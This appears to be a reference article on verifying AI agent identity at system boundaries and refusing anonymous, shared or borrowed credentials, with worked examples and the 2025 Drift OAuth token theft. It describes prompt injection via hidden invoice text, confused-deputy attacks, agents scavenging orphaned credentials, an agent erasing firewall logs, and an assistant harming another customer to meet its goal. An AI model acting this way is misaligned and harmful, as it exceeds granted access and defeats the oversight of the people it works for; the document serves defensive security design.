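# Checking the identity of AI agents at system boundaries and refusing anonymous or shared credentials

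## Agents, credentials and what counts as anonymous or shared

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on other systems, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies and individuals use agents to answer customers, write code, buy goods and manage calendars. Almost all of this work requires the agent to send requests to systems outside its own program, such as a calendar to book a meeting or a bank to pay an invoice. Each system accepts or refuses requests independently, and the point at which a request passes to such a system is a system boundary.

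Computer systems have checked the identity of callers at their boundaries for decades. The usual methods assume a person who logs in or a program that does the same thing every day, and agents fit neither description well. Many present a key that a dozen other programs also use, the login of the person they work for, or no credential at all. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, advises that high-security systems never allow anonymous access. Applying either recommendation requires knowing what "anonymous" and "shared" cover, which depends in part on how one defines an agent.

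### One request to a calendar service

An office manager asks her scheduling agent to find an hour on Thursday when four colleagues are free and book it. The agent's program passes her instruction to a language model, along with a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and gives details such as whose calendar to check and on which day. The program turns this text into a web request, sends it to the calendar service over an encrypted connection and passes the reply to the model, which picks the next step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), points out that this loop can run several times before the person gets an answer. Here the calendar service might receive five requests, four to read calendars and one to write an event.

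Each request is a few lines of text. One line names the operation, another names the server, and a third, the authorization header, holds the credential, typically a long string of random-looking characters. The service cannot observe the office manager, the model or the original instruction, so it has to identify the caller from those lines and the connection that carried them.

An identifier is a name that picks out one agent, such as "scheduling-agent". By itself it proves nothing, because any program can send any name. A credential is what the agent presents to support its claim to an identifier or a permission, such as a password, a key or a signed certificate. Authentication means checking that the caller is who it claims to be, and authorization means deciding what an authenticated caller may do. If the scheduling agent tries to delete the managing director's calendar, the request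 should fail even if authentication succeeds, because nobody gave this agent permission to delete anything.

Delegation means giving an agent part of a person's or another agent's authority, while both remain visible to the receiving system. An agent that logs in with the office manager's password also acts with her authority, but the calendar service has only her name on record. South calls this impersonation and wants delegation to replace it. According to South, when an agent acts for somebody, the service needs separate evidence that the software is the agent it claims to be and that this particular user granted this particular permission.

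### OAuth and the two sorts of token

OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for delegation on the web, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to tools and data, relies on it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) distinguishes four roles. The office manager is the resource owner because she controls access to the calendar. The scheduling agent is the client, the authorization server issues tokens, and the resource server, here the calendar service, accepts them. Usually, the agent sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves specific permissions, such as reading calendars and adding events. The authorization server sends back a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service validates it before responding.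 The agent never receives the manager's password. The token has a scope (the permitted operations) and a lifetime, and it should also have an audience, the one system meant to accept it.

Hardt's reasons for this design, given in 2012, could equally describe agents today. One of his examples is a printing service that needs a customer's photos from another site. Before OAuth, the customer gave the service her password, which it had to store, usually in readable form. The service gained access to far more than the photos, with no time limit. A break-in at any such service exposed everything the password protected. The customer could cut off a service only by changing her password, which cut off all the others too.

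OAuth alone does not establish which agent is calling. The client has a client ID, the name under which it registered with the authorization server, but South considers this ID too uninformative to serve as an agent's identity.

A bearer token is a credential that works equally well for anyone who holds it, as Jones and Hardt (2012) define it in the part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* on bearer tokens. The alternative is proof of possession, where the caller gives evidence, usually a signature, that it holds the private key tied to the credential. A private key is a secret that a program uses to compute signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The agent signs each request afresh, so a thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, adds this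 protection to OAuth tokens. A thief who copies both the token and the key can still sign requests as the agent.

Jones and Hardt prescribe different replies for authentication and authorization failures. A request without any credential gets the status code 401 and a line naming the type of credential that the service accepts. An expired or revoked token also gets 401, along with the reason. A valid token that does not permit the requested operation gets 403. Web servers therefore already have a standard way to refuse unidentified agents.

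Who issued the credential matters as much as its form. A trust domain is the set of systems that accept identities from the same issuer. In SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running software, every identifier starts with the trust domain, followed by a path such as billing/payments. Every system in the domain can check an identity document against the domain's root keys. SPIFFE's advice is to keep a test laboratory and a production environment in separate domains, so one company may have several. If the calendar service belongs to the office manager's employer, the agent and the service can share an issuer. If it belongs to another firm, the agent's identity document may be genuine but useless there, because that firm has no reason to trust the issuer.

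### Four kinds of credential

A request is anonymous when nothing in it ties it to a particular agent or responsible party. The simplest example is a request with no authorization header, such as when a program asks a calendar service for the list of public holidays and gets it. Other anonymous requests do include a credential. MCP's method for handling large numbers of clients let any of them register with a server and immediately receive a client ID. South objects that this fills the server with anonymous clients, because open registration creates IDs with no link to a developer, an organisation or anyone accountable. If the server blocks a program's ID, the program can immediately register for a new one.

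A generic credential is a default or service account that belongs to no particular agent. For example, the installer of the calendar software might create an account called "automation" and print its password in the manual. Two years later, several agents might be logging in with it because it was available. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), opens with an invented story of this kind. In 2030, a household's agents try to speed up its internet connection by entering the default credentials on nearby wireless access points, and they end up on a defence contractor's network. An access point could record only that somebody used the factory password.

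A shared credential is one held by several agents or people whom the receiving system cannot tell apart. A common example is the API key, a fixed string that a service issues so that programs can call it. A team might paste the same key into the configuration of its scheduling agent, its travel agent and an old reporting script. NIST objects that such keys "do not prove identity", because any person or service with access to the key can make the call.

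A borrowed credential is a person's own password, session or account that an agent uses, making the agent appear to be that person. For example, an office manager lends a credential when she types her calendar password into an agent's settings page. According to NIST, lending credentials has quickly become a common way to give agents access, and it is especially hard to deal with in consumer services, where the company has little or no control over the agent and may struggle to tell it from a human customer.

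The four overlap. A generic account nearly always ends up with several users, and a borrowed login has two from the start. An account's records show whether it is generic or belongs to a person, but deciding whether a credential is shared takes more thought.

### A test for sharing

This reference treats a credential as shared if the receiving system cannot tell its holders apart and cannot cut off one without the others. The test is this reference's own and does not come from a standard. The second condition restates Hardt's complaint about passwords. The first reflects accountability for each transaction, which NIST describes as a core purpose of identity management. The two conditions normally go together, since a system can hardly block a caller it cannot distinguish from the others.

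The test for telling holders apart must rely on evidence that one holder could not produce in place of another; otherwise it works only as long as everybody is honest. Somebody must also know how many holders there are, and the calendar service usually cannot find out. By Jones and Hardt's definition, two holders of a bearer token are indistinguishable, so a token becomes shared as soon as a second program obtains it, even if nothing in the requests changes. The test is therefore useful to people who issue credentials or review an arrangement, but a server cannot run it on each incoming request.

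An agent may work in the office manager's own browser, where she has already logged in to the calendar. It clicks and types as she would, and its requests carry the same session token as hers, so the credential is both shared and borrowed. South judges it nearly impossible to separate the agent's actions from the user's. To stop the agent, the service would have to end the session, which would log her out as well. An agent that runs on her laptop under her own local account also uses a shared and borrowed credential. NIST adds that such an agent acts with all her access and undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show afterwards who did something.

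Software that fills in a form for her to read and submit is merely her tool, like a browser's autofill, and the session has only one holder. When the software picks the actions and nobody approves them one by one, two decision-makers share the session. South contrasts a click or a submitted form, which is a clear and auditable grant of intent, with an agent, which has to interpret a loose instruction and work out for itself what the instruction permits. Agents that ask before every booking fall somewhere between, but this middle position is not very stable because, as NIST warns, people who face a stream of such prompts learn to click "allow" without reading.

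An API key held by several agents is a shared credential even if each agent adds its own name to its requests. If ten agents hold one key and each puts its name in a header, the service's log may show 40 calls from scheduling-agent and 12 from travel-agent, but any holder of the key can use any of the ten names. If the service blocks requests marked travel-agent, somebody can get that agent past the block by changing the name in its settings. The header is therefore an identifier with no credential behind it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards in this area, find a similar weakness in the "agent cards" of Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which operators write to advertise an agent's name and skills. A signature can link a card to its publisher's key, but no third party vouches for the model or the behaviour behind the card.

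The header is still useful, for example when a team needs to find out which of its own agents is stuck in a loop. It can also be made reliable by adding a gateway, an intermediate server in front of the calendar. Suppose each of the ten agents authenticates to the gateway, and only the gateway holds the group key. The gateway checks each agent, writes its name into the header and forwards the request. South describes gateways that do roughly this for older systems, exchanging an agent's own token for the simple API key that the system behind expects. The gateway then decides whether to accept or refuse each request, and it can tell the agents apart and cut off any one of them. This arrangement fails if an agent has its own copy of the key and another route to the calendar.

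A key can be unique to one caller even when nobody knows who owns it. Three years ago the calendar service issued a key, and one program has used it every night since. The developer who requested it has left, and no record remains of whose program it is. The key is not shared, because the service can recognise this caller and revoke the key without affecting anyone else, but few administrators would be content with it. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human principal (the person or organisation answerable for them), from "thick" identity, which distinguishes AI agents from one another as agents. The forgotten key supplies no thin identity. It does let the service distinguish one caller, though in a far weaker sense than Arbel and colleagues intend. With the group key, the service has the responsible company on file but cannot tell which of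 its ten agents called.

Whether the forgotten key is anonymous depends partly on how the word is defined. Under the definition above it is not, because it ties each request to one particular agent. South, who applies the word to clients with no accountable party behind them, would probably call the key anonymous. Either way, a credential can be unshared and still not deserve acceptance. The forgotten key shows why specialists in non-human identity argue, as Otsuka and colleagues report, that every issued identity needs an owner of record.

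### Where the answer depends on the count

In these three cases it makes no difference how one counts agents, but it does when a sub-agent uses its parent's token. For example, the scheduling agent might start a second agent to find a meeting room and pass its own token along. The calendar service then receives both agents' requests under one token, and revoking the token stops both. If the room-finder is a separate program, perhaps from another supplier, the token is clearly shared. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, the household's assistant brings in small models from one company and a network analysis service that uses another company's model, and afterwards nobody can tell which of them did what. But developers also use "sub-agent" when the same program calls the same model again with a narrower instruction. The maker of one model, Kimi K2.5, advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents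 directed by the model itself. One may reasonably regard such a swarm as a single agent doing several things at once, in which case the token has one holder.

Passing on the whole token also gives the room-finder permission to write when it only needs to read, a fault that does not depend on the count. Otsuka and colleagues describe the principle of scope attenuation, which requires every step in a chain of delegation to narrow the set of permitted actions.

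The hardest case is many copies of one agent sharing one identifier. On a busy Monday, the employer runs 200 copies of the scheduling agent, all with the same software and settings. SPIFFE expressly allows them to share a name. Its identifiers belong to a workload, which it defines as a single piece of software, deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, and a workload may have many running instances. Otsuka and colleagues, however, write that workload identity distinguishes the instances when thousands run at once. Both statements can be true because the issuing system checks each process before giving it an identity document. The infrastructure therefore has a way to tell the copies apart, even if all their documents carry the same name.

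If all 200 copies read one key from a common file, the calendar service cannot tell them apart. If each copy has its own key and its own certificate under the common name, the service can distinguish copy 31 from copy 32, provided it records the certificates and not only the name. It can then refuse copy 31, at least until that copy gets a new certificate.

If the copies use one key, the test cannot show whether 200 agents share it or one agent has it to itself. The answer depends on which of at least three possible meanings "the agent" has.

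| If "the agent" means | 200 copies with one key | A sub-agent with its parent's token |
|---|---|---|
| the software | One holder, so not shared | One holder if both run the same program, two if they run different ones |
| the running copy | 200 holders, so shared | Two holders, unless the sub-agent runs inside the parent's own process |
| the task | As many holders as there are tasks in progress, so normally shared | One holder if finding the room is part of booking the meeting, two if it is a task of its own |

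Arbel and colleagues think that all three pick the wrong unit, at least for legal purposes, because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals that led to the harm. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Betty does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna instead does not deter Betty. If each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat the pair as one. By the same reasoning, copies of a model that pursue a common goal are one agent, and copies with rival goals are several, whatever their names and keys. They concede that this is hard to apply, because agents copy themselves, acquire new weights and instructions, and may behave alike while pursuing different goals. They propose a kind of company that humans own and AIs run, with a digital certificate for every official act, so that outsiders deal with one legal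 entity however many copies it contains.

A calendar service cannot inspect an agent's goals, but it can count as separate whatever somebody may want to stop separately. If the new release of the scheduling agent has a fault, the employer wants to stop all 200 copies. If copy 31 has read a meeting invitation with hidden instructions and begun to follow them, stopping that copy is enough. If the office manager changes her mind about Thursday, only her task should end, and the copy working on it can go on serving other people. All three situations are ordinary, which is a good argument for recording the software, the copy and the task separately with each request, since a single name could identify only one of them. Otsuka and colleagues similarly distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running workload and the delegated permission, and they warn that solutions go wrong when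 people conflate them.

*Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) cautions that giving short-lived agent instances their own identities could add needless complexity and create privacy and management problems. It also notes that several agents may share one device, and one agent may use several devices and sessions at once, so neither a device nor a session can serve as an agent's identity. It says an agent should stay recognisable when its device, runtime or session changes, which favours a lasting name.

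In a NIST paper released for public comment in February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked whether the metadata of an agent's identity should be fixed or ephemeral, lasting for instance only as long as a task, and whether an identity should belong to particular hardware, particular software or an organisation. In a later post that draws on the comments, NIST does not choose between fixed and ephemeral identity, but it does say that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials and permissions. This removes some of the difficulty, because an identifier and a credential need not have the same lifespan. The scheduling agent can keep one name for years, receive a new credential every hour and carry a separate reference to its current task. It is still unsettled which of these a receiving system should require, and *Agentic Communication Networks* names what constitutes an agent's identity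 on a network as the first challenge for research.

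## Why a system should refuse credentials that do not identify one agent

However agents are counted, a system sometimes receives a request whose credential could belong to several of them. It can refuse the request or accept it without knowing which agent called. Accepting is common. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

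The argument for refusing has four premises:

1. People must be able to attribute every action to one agent and one responsible party.
2. Permissions can be narrow only if the receiving system can tell its callers apart.
3. People must be able to stop one faulty agent without stopping the others.
4. Only the receiving system can enforce any of this against callers that it does not run.

When each agent has its own credential, a system can trace actions to that agent, give it only the permissions it needs and stop it without stopping others. These benefits alone justify only asking callers to get such credentials. The case for refusing other credentials also depends on the premise about enforcement, because callers may ignore the request, and a system that still accepts their old key has no other way to make them comply.

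In an August 2026 post, NIST calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". It argues that when several people or agents use one credential, nobody can verify both the identity and the permissions of whoever attempted a transaction. NIST says this loss of accountability does the most damage in sectors that rely on non-repudiation, such as financial transactions and the sharing of health information. It also considers static keys and long-lived tokens weak evidence of identity, and says people leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. NIST blames the loss and misuse of such tokens for numerous substantial security incidents, but does not list any.

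The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal (a party with its own identity) with unique keys or certificates. It also recommends that operators keep a registry of trusted agents and deny access to any agent or key not in it.

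Guidance on agents increasingly combines these demands into a principle of traceable identity. Each agent gets a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials that are limited in scope and time. This lets counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, investigators attribute an action to an agent or deployment, and people intervene when a system malfunctions or causes harm. Attribution to a deployment is a weaker requirement than the first premise, because one deployment may contain many agents. Narrow permissions fall under a separate principle, least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its current task requires.

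### Forty agents and one key

A company runs forty agents that work in another firm's accounting service. The agents form ten groups of four, and each group needs three permissions that no other group needs. For example, the payroll group reads timesheets, calculates pay and submits the monthly run, while the supplier group reads invoices, matches them to orders and schedules payments. During setup, somebody requested one API key and pasted it into forty configuration files.

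If ten agents share a key and each needs three permissions that no other agent needs, the key must carry all 30. Each agent can then use 27 permissions it doesn't need.

One night the service records a payment of £18,000 to a supplier that nobody at the company recognises. Only the four agents in the supplier group needed to schedule payments, but all forty agents shared a key that allowed it. The log entry therefore doesn't show which of the forty made the payment, or whether someone outside the company used a copy of the key. If one of the agents was responsible, revoking the key would stop it but would also stop the 39 that did nothing wrong.

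The company could also have requested a key for each group, or a credential for each agent:

| | One key for all forty | One key per group | One credential per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions on each credential | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Suspects behind one log entry | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Innocent agents stopped by revoking it | 39 | 3 | 0 |

The only reasons to replace ten group keys with forty individual credentials are to attribute actions to individual agents and to stop agents individually, because the ten keys already remove all the excess permissions.

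The 39 agents that aren't at fault matter even if nobody ever revokes the group key, because they make revoking it more expensive. Suppose an hour of one agent's work is worth £50, and the company suspects that a faulty agent is causing £500 of damage an hour. With separate credentials, stopping that agent costs £50 an hour, so the decision is easy. With the group key, the company has to stop all forty agents at a cost of £2,000 an hour, so a manager who compares that with the damage will leave them running.

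Issuing a new key does not help much while the culprit is unknown, because the culprit gets the new key too. The company could split the agents into two halves with a key each, wait for the next bad payment, and then split the half whose key was used. Six rounds would be enough to find one agent among forty, provided it misbehaved in every round. By then the company might have made six more bad payments, and most of the innocent agents would still be sharing keys.

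Separate credentials limit what a thief gets from a leaked key, but they do not make leaks rarer. Suppose each of the company's forty agents has a 1% chance of leaking its key in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, whether the company uses one key or forty. A leaked shared key opens all 30 permissions, so the company can expect to expose about 10 permissions a year (0.33 × 30). With separate credentials, a group's three permissions leak only if one of its own four agents leaks its key. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, so the company can expect to expose about 1.2 permissions a year across the ten groups. The 1% is invented, and leaks would hardly be independent if all forty keys sat in the same vault, where one break-in would expose everything.

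A borrowed login has only two holders, but it can mislead an investigator more than the group key does, because anyone reading the log will believe the finance director made the payment herself. An anonymous request leaves no list of suspects, and the service can stop the caller only by blocking a network address or closing the operation to everyone.

### Attribution: the company's own logs

The company may answer that it already knows which agent did what. Its own software starts the forty agents, passes on their requests and logs each request with the agent's name and the time. Somebody can find out which agent scheduled the payment by looking up the right minute in that log, so the accounting service doesn't need to identify the agent.

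A company can often match its own log to the service's log. Its program can attach a unique reference to each request, and if the service records the reference, the matching is easy. Without that reference, the service's log is nearly useless. SC Media, a security trade publication, describes an agent that processes expense reports using a static key. The log shows that a service account made a call to the expenses system, but not which employee's expense led to the call.

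The internal log does not record requests made outside the company's software, so a thief who uses a copy of the key elsewhere leaves no entry. The missing entry is a clue only if the log is otherwise complete, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Otsuka and colleagues report that in systems built on MCP, records are scattered across the logs of individual tools, and no unified trail connects a user's request to the calls that followed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which planning, retrieval and execution agents approve payments together, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which of them caused an error when a payment goes wrong.

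An agent may also be able to change the log. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it does both. The guidance recommends running agents where they cannot write to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system records. The accounting service's log would be well suited to this because no agent at the company can edit it. But the agents use a group key, so the log cannot be used to check the company's account of which agent acted.

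A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server stands between an agent and the services it uses. Some servers accepted tokens that another service had issued and passed them along. MCP's *Security Best Practices* (2025) prohibits this "token passthrough", partly because the server cannot tell its clients apart when they call with such tokens, which damages accountability and the audit trail.

Suppose next that the company denies that any of its agents scheduled the payment. Its internal log is evidence from only one side of the dispute. The API key is weak evidence, because the accounting firm sees the key in every request and could have written this one itself. A signature is much better evidence, because the firm never holds the private key. Mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates, proves who opened the connection. But both ends share the keys that protect the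 messages afterwards, so a stored transcript cannot show an outsider which end wrote a particular request unless the agent signed the request itself. The Directorate therefore overstates what mutual TLS can prove when it recommends it "to ensure non-repudiation".

The objection that internal logs can already show which agent acted is mostly right when one organisation runs both the agents and the service, keeps its logs out of the agents' reach, and wants to reconstruct events afterwards. It is weak when different firms run the agents and the service, or when the key may have leaked.

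### Attribution: who pays

Identifying the agent does not decide who is liable. Even if the log proves that agent 7 scheduled the £18,000 payment, the agent cannot owe the money, because it has no legal personality. Liability might fall on the company that ran the agent, the supplier of its software, the employee who gave it a careless instruction, or an outsider who tricked it. Otsuka and colleagues find that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. They note that the European Union's AI Act classifies risks but does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate.

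A further objection is that liability does not require identifying an agent. The accounting firm's contract may make the company liable for everything done with its key, in which case the firm can bill the company without knowing which of the forty agents was at fault. This is a good objection because it separates the two halves of the premise. The firm needs only a responsible party to bill, and the group key identifies one.

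But the contract only moves the loss to the company without finding the fault, and the company now has a strong reason to want agent 7's name, if only to decide whether it has a claim against a software supplier. A service that deals with thousands of callers, under different terms or none at all, also cannot assume that somebody has agreed to pay for any loss caused by using a key.

The Directorate advises organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, which treats liability as separate from the technical record. This separation seems right, because applying any liability rule would require knowing who acted, but a credential cannot establish who should be liable. Liability therefore gives a system good reason to refuse a key with no owner on file, but a weaker reason to refuse a group key whose owner has accepted responsibility in writing.

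### Narrow permissions and the misled agent

A shared credential needs every permission that any of its holders needs, so the excess permissions in the forty-agent example come from the differences between the groups. If all forty agents did the same work, the credential would need only three permissions, and sharing it would give no agent any extra ones. The argument from permissions is therefore not a reason to refuse a credential shared by identical copies of one agent with one job.

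Separate credentials do not guarantee narrow permissions either. The company could issue 40 of them and, to save trouble, give each one all 30 permissions. NIST warns that moving to modern authorization protocols does not automatically solve the problem, because broad, role-based access persists because of old technology, poor implementation and accumulated permissions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government standard, avoids this problem by giving each agent a unique identity through distinct roles, responsibilities and access privileges.

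The company could have each agent's program offer the model only the three tools that its group needs, even though the key behind them opens all 30 operations. This restriction holds only while the agent calls the service through those tools. An agent that can also run commands on its machine can read the key from the configuration file and use it to request any of the 30 operations. NIST describes similar behaviour, noting that agents may try several paths to a goal, use unexpected tools, and even exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials to gain more access. An operation that the accounting service itself rejects will fail whichever path the agent takes.

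A harder objection is that harm can still happen when agents have separate credentials and narrow permissions. For example, agent 7 belongs to the supplier group and has its own credential with only three permissions. It opens an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to change the supplier's bank details and pay at once. The agent schedules the payment. The service verifies the signature, confirms that agent 7 may schedule payments, and accepts the request. The money is lost even though every check worked correctly.

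Security specialists call this a confused deputy. A deputy is a program that has its own permissions and acts on requests from others. It is confused when someone with fewer permissions gets it to use its permissions for them. The attacker who wrote the invoice has no account at the accounting service, but can still act there if agent 7 carries out the attacker's request.

Programmers can often prevent ordinary software from mistaking data for commands. A database query, for instance, can have marked slots for a customer's text, and the database will never treat their contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this solution is not available for language models. A model receives the operator's instructions and the invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no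 built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking the untrusted part, training the model to give it less weight or trying to detect attacks. David C doubts that anybody will ever remove the risk completely, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

Current methods authenticate what Otsuka and colleagues call the container of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its content, meaning the model, its instructions and the intent behind its next action. A valid credential may even delay the discovery of an attack. The Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at installation, and other agents came to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts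 and approve payments. Because these actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate.

An agent can also harm someone without having been tricked. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounts a news report of an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list simply because this achieved what its user had asked for.

Refusing shared credentials does not prevent any of these harms, but narrow permissions do limit their size. Narrow permissions are David C's main recommendation. He argues that because nobody can make the model safe from confusion, designers should use ordinary, predictable software to constrain what it can do. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person would get. A stranger may send an invoice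 but may not schedule payments, so an agent that reads strangers' invoices should not schedule payments either.

Under that rule, the supplier group's three permissions are too many for one agent. The company would have to use one agent to read invoices and another to pay them, with a check between them that planted text cannot bypass. The accounting service can enforce this split only if it can tell the two agents apart, because if they share a key, the agent that reads invoices can also pay them.

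With the group key, an agent that followed the hidden line in the invoice could have used any of 30 permissions instead of three, including permission to run payroll. The confused deputy is thus a strong objection to the claim that identity makes agents safe. But it supports the narrower claim that each agent should have few permissions, which is only possible if the service can tell callers with different jobs apart.

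### Stopping one agent, and services where it hardly matters

The owner of a faulty agent can usually stop it by ending its process, which is quicker than revoking the credential and leaves the other 39 agents running. But the owner must know which process is at fault and control the machine it runs on. The accounting firm meets neither condition, and if the attacker has copied the key to his own machine, the company does not control that machine either. In those cases, only revoking the credential stops the requests.

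Revocation also has to work in the middle of a task. SC Media suggests testing whether the organisation can withdraw one user's access and immediately end everything that any agent is doing on that user's behalf. A group key fails this test because the service cannot pick out that user's requests. Even with separate credentials, revocation may fail if a system checks permissions when the task starts and then relies on the stored result. The Directorate warns of the same weakness, which lets an attacker exploit a stale "allow" decision.

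Some fleets do not need to single out the faulty agent. If the company's agents keep nothing between tasks and restart in seconds, it can stop all forty, change the key and restart them with little disruption. Restarting may also clear planted text that misled the faulty agent. If the fault is a defect in the software, however, restarting will not fix it, and the faulty agent will return with the rest.

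Some services would also gain nothing useful from identifying each agent. For example, forty agents might share one key to a program on a company's closed network that returns the dates of public holidays. The program has one operation, changes nothing and holds nothing secret. Separate keys would show which agent looked up a date, but that information would be of no use. The agents all need the same permission, so separate keys wouldn't allow tighter access either. An agent stuck in a loop might overload the program, but a limit on requests from each machine would deal with that.

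NIST's "all contexts" is hard to defend here, and so is an unconditional rule to deny every unregistered key. Exceptions do carry real risks, because they can spread. Somebody may add staff birthdays to the holiday table next year, and a service that was harmless would then give personal information to anybody with the key. Agents may also reuse the key elsewhere because it is at hand. These risks are reasons to review the exception when the service changes and to make sure that its key opens nothing else. If the data really is harmless, the simplest course is to drop the key and let the program answer anybody on the network, since a group key in forty files might one day open something more valuable.

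The exception applies only to a service where a stranger could make every permitted request without harming anybody. Read-only access is not enough, because an agent that can only read payroll can still disclose everybody's salary. The question is broader for public websites, because their callers may have good reasons to remain unknown.

### Why the receiving system has to refuse

Even if the company issues and installs forty credentials, the old key still works until the accounting service stops accepting it. Copies may survive in a backup or log file, or on a former contractor's laptop. The company can delete the copies it knows about, but only the service can make the others useless.

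This applies even more strongly when the callers belong to many organisations. The accounting firm has no authority over their configuration files and cannot inspect them. It can reliably control only its own replies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires servers to validate that the tokens they receive were issued specifically for their use. A client that sends the wrong token is also at fault, but the rule does not depend on clients behaving correctly. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar model of trust between user, agent and service, in which the service must itself verify the agent rather than rely on the user's trust in it.

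A service often cannot detect when agents share a credential. If it requires each agent to have its own, a company can register one agent and paste that agent's credential into forty files. Each request then appears to come from a properly registered agent. A rule against shared credentials may therefore seem ineffective if it relies on the honesty of the people it restrains.

A service can recognise a request with no credential, a factory-default account, a key with no owner on file and a key that its own records assign to a team. It can also require credentials that are harder to share, such as signatures made with a private key that stays on one machine. None of this proves that a credential has a single holder, but a rule against shared credentials turns sharing from the normal arrangement into a breach by a named company. If agent 7's credential then turns up in forty places, the service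 has grounds to revoke it.

The premise is weaker inside one organisation. A company that runs both the agents and the accounting system can order its teams to change, or it can have a gateway check each agent and keep using the single key behind it. The company can choose which component checks each agent, but the check must happen before the agent acts.

An outside service has a harder choice when a customer's gateway connects with one key for forty agents. The customer can tell the agents apart and stop any one of them, but the service can do neither. This may be good enough if the customer is reliable and can be reached at night. Otherwise, the service can stop one agent only by cutting off all forty.

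### When to refuse outright

The strongest reason to refuse a credential that does not identify one agent is that the service cannot use it to stop one agent without stopping the others. Neither logs nor contracts can replace that ability once someone unknown has the key. This reason applies where a request can move money, alter records or disclose something private, and where the service does not control the callers. The accounting service meets both conditions and should refuse the group key.

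The need to know which agent acted is a reason to refuse shared or anonymous credentials where the two sides may later disagree about who did what, as with payments and health records. In an organisation with protected logs and a single owner for all its agents, it is only a reason to prefer separate credentials. Any consequential service should still refuse a key that no one is responsible for.

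The need to keep permissions narrow justifies refusing any credential that combines the access of agents with different jobs. Copies that do the same job need the same permissions, so a service can justify requiring separate credentials for them only if it needs to stop or trace each copy individually.

The premise about enforcement determines who must require separate credentials, but it adds no further reason to want them. The receiving system must require them from outside callers, while inside one organisation a gateway can do this equally well. A service willing to answer unidentified callers loses little by accepting a shared key. Separate credentials there are a matter of tidiness, to be weighed against the work of issuing and renewing them.

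## Three incidents in which a valid credential was in the wrong hands

A service that refuses anonymous and shared credentials can still let in the wrong caller. It will accept one agent's bearer token from a thief, or from another agent that finds the token in a file and uses it for a job the token's owner never intended. The first happened at hundreds of companies in August 2025, and the second at a small software firm in April 2026. In a third case, in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI obtained credentials at another company, and for several days nobody there knew who ran them.

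### The Drift tokens, August 2025

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, sales and support requests. An administrator logged in to Salesforce and approved the connection, and Salesforce issued OAuth tokens that only Drift was supposed to use. These included refresh tokens, which let Drift get a new access token when the old one expired, without asking the administrator again.

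Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its notices, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. Between March and June the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. The intruder then entered Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems.

Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the misuse began as early as 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. The intruder exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Neither the advisory nor Salesloft's notices give a number of victims, but Google's threat group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.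 That figure is best read as a count of targets, because at least one of them lost nothing.

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, found that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder spent parts of the next few days learning how the records were organised and how many there were, then exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases on 17 August in less than three and a half minutes. Some customers had pasted credentials into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anybody had used them.

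Salesloft detected a problem on 20 August, twelve days after the earliest known misuse. That day, it worked with Salesforce to revoke every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce. In its first notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. On 23 August, six days after the export, Cloudflare learned that it was a victim.

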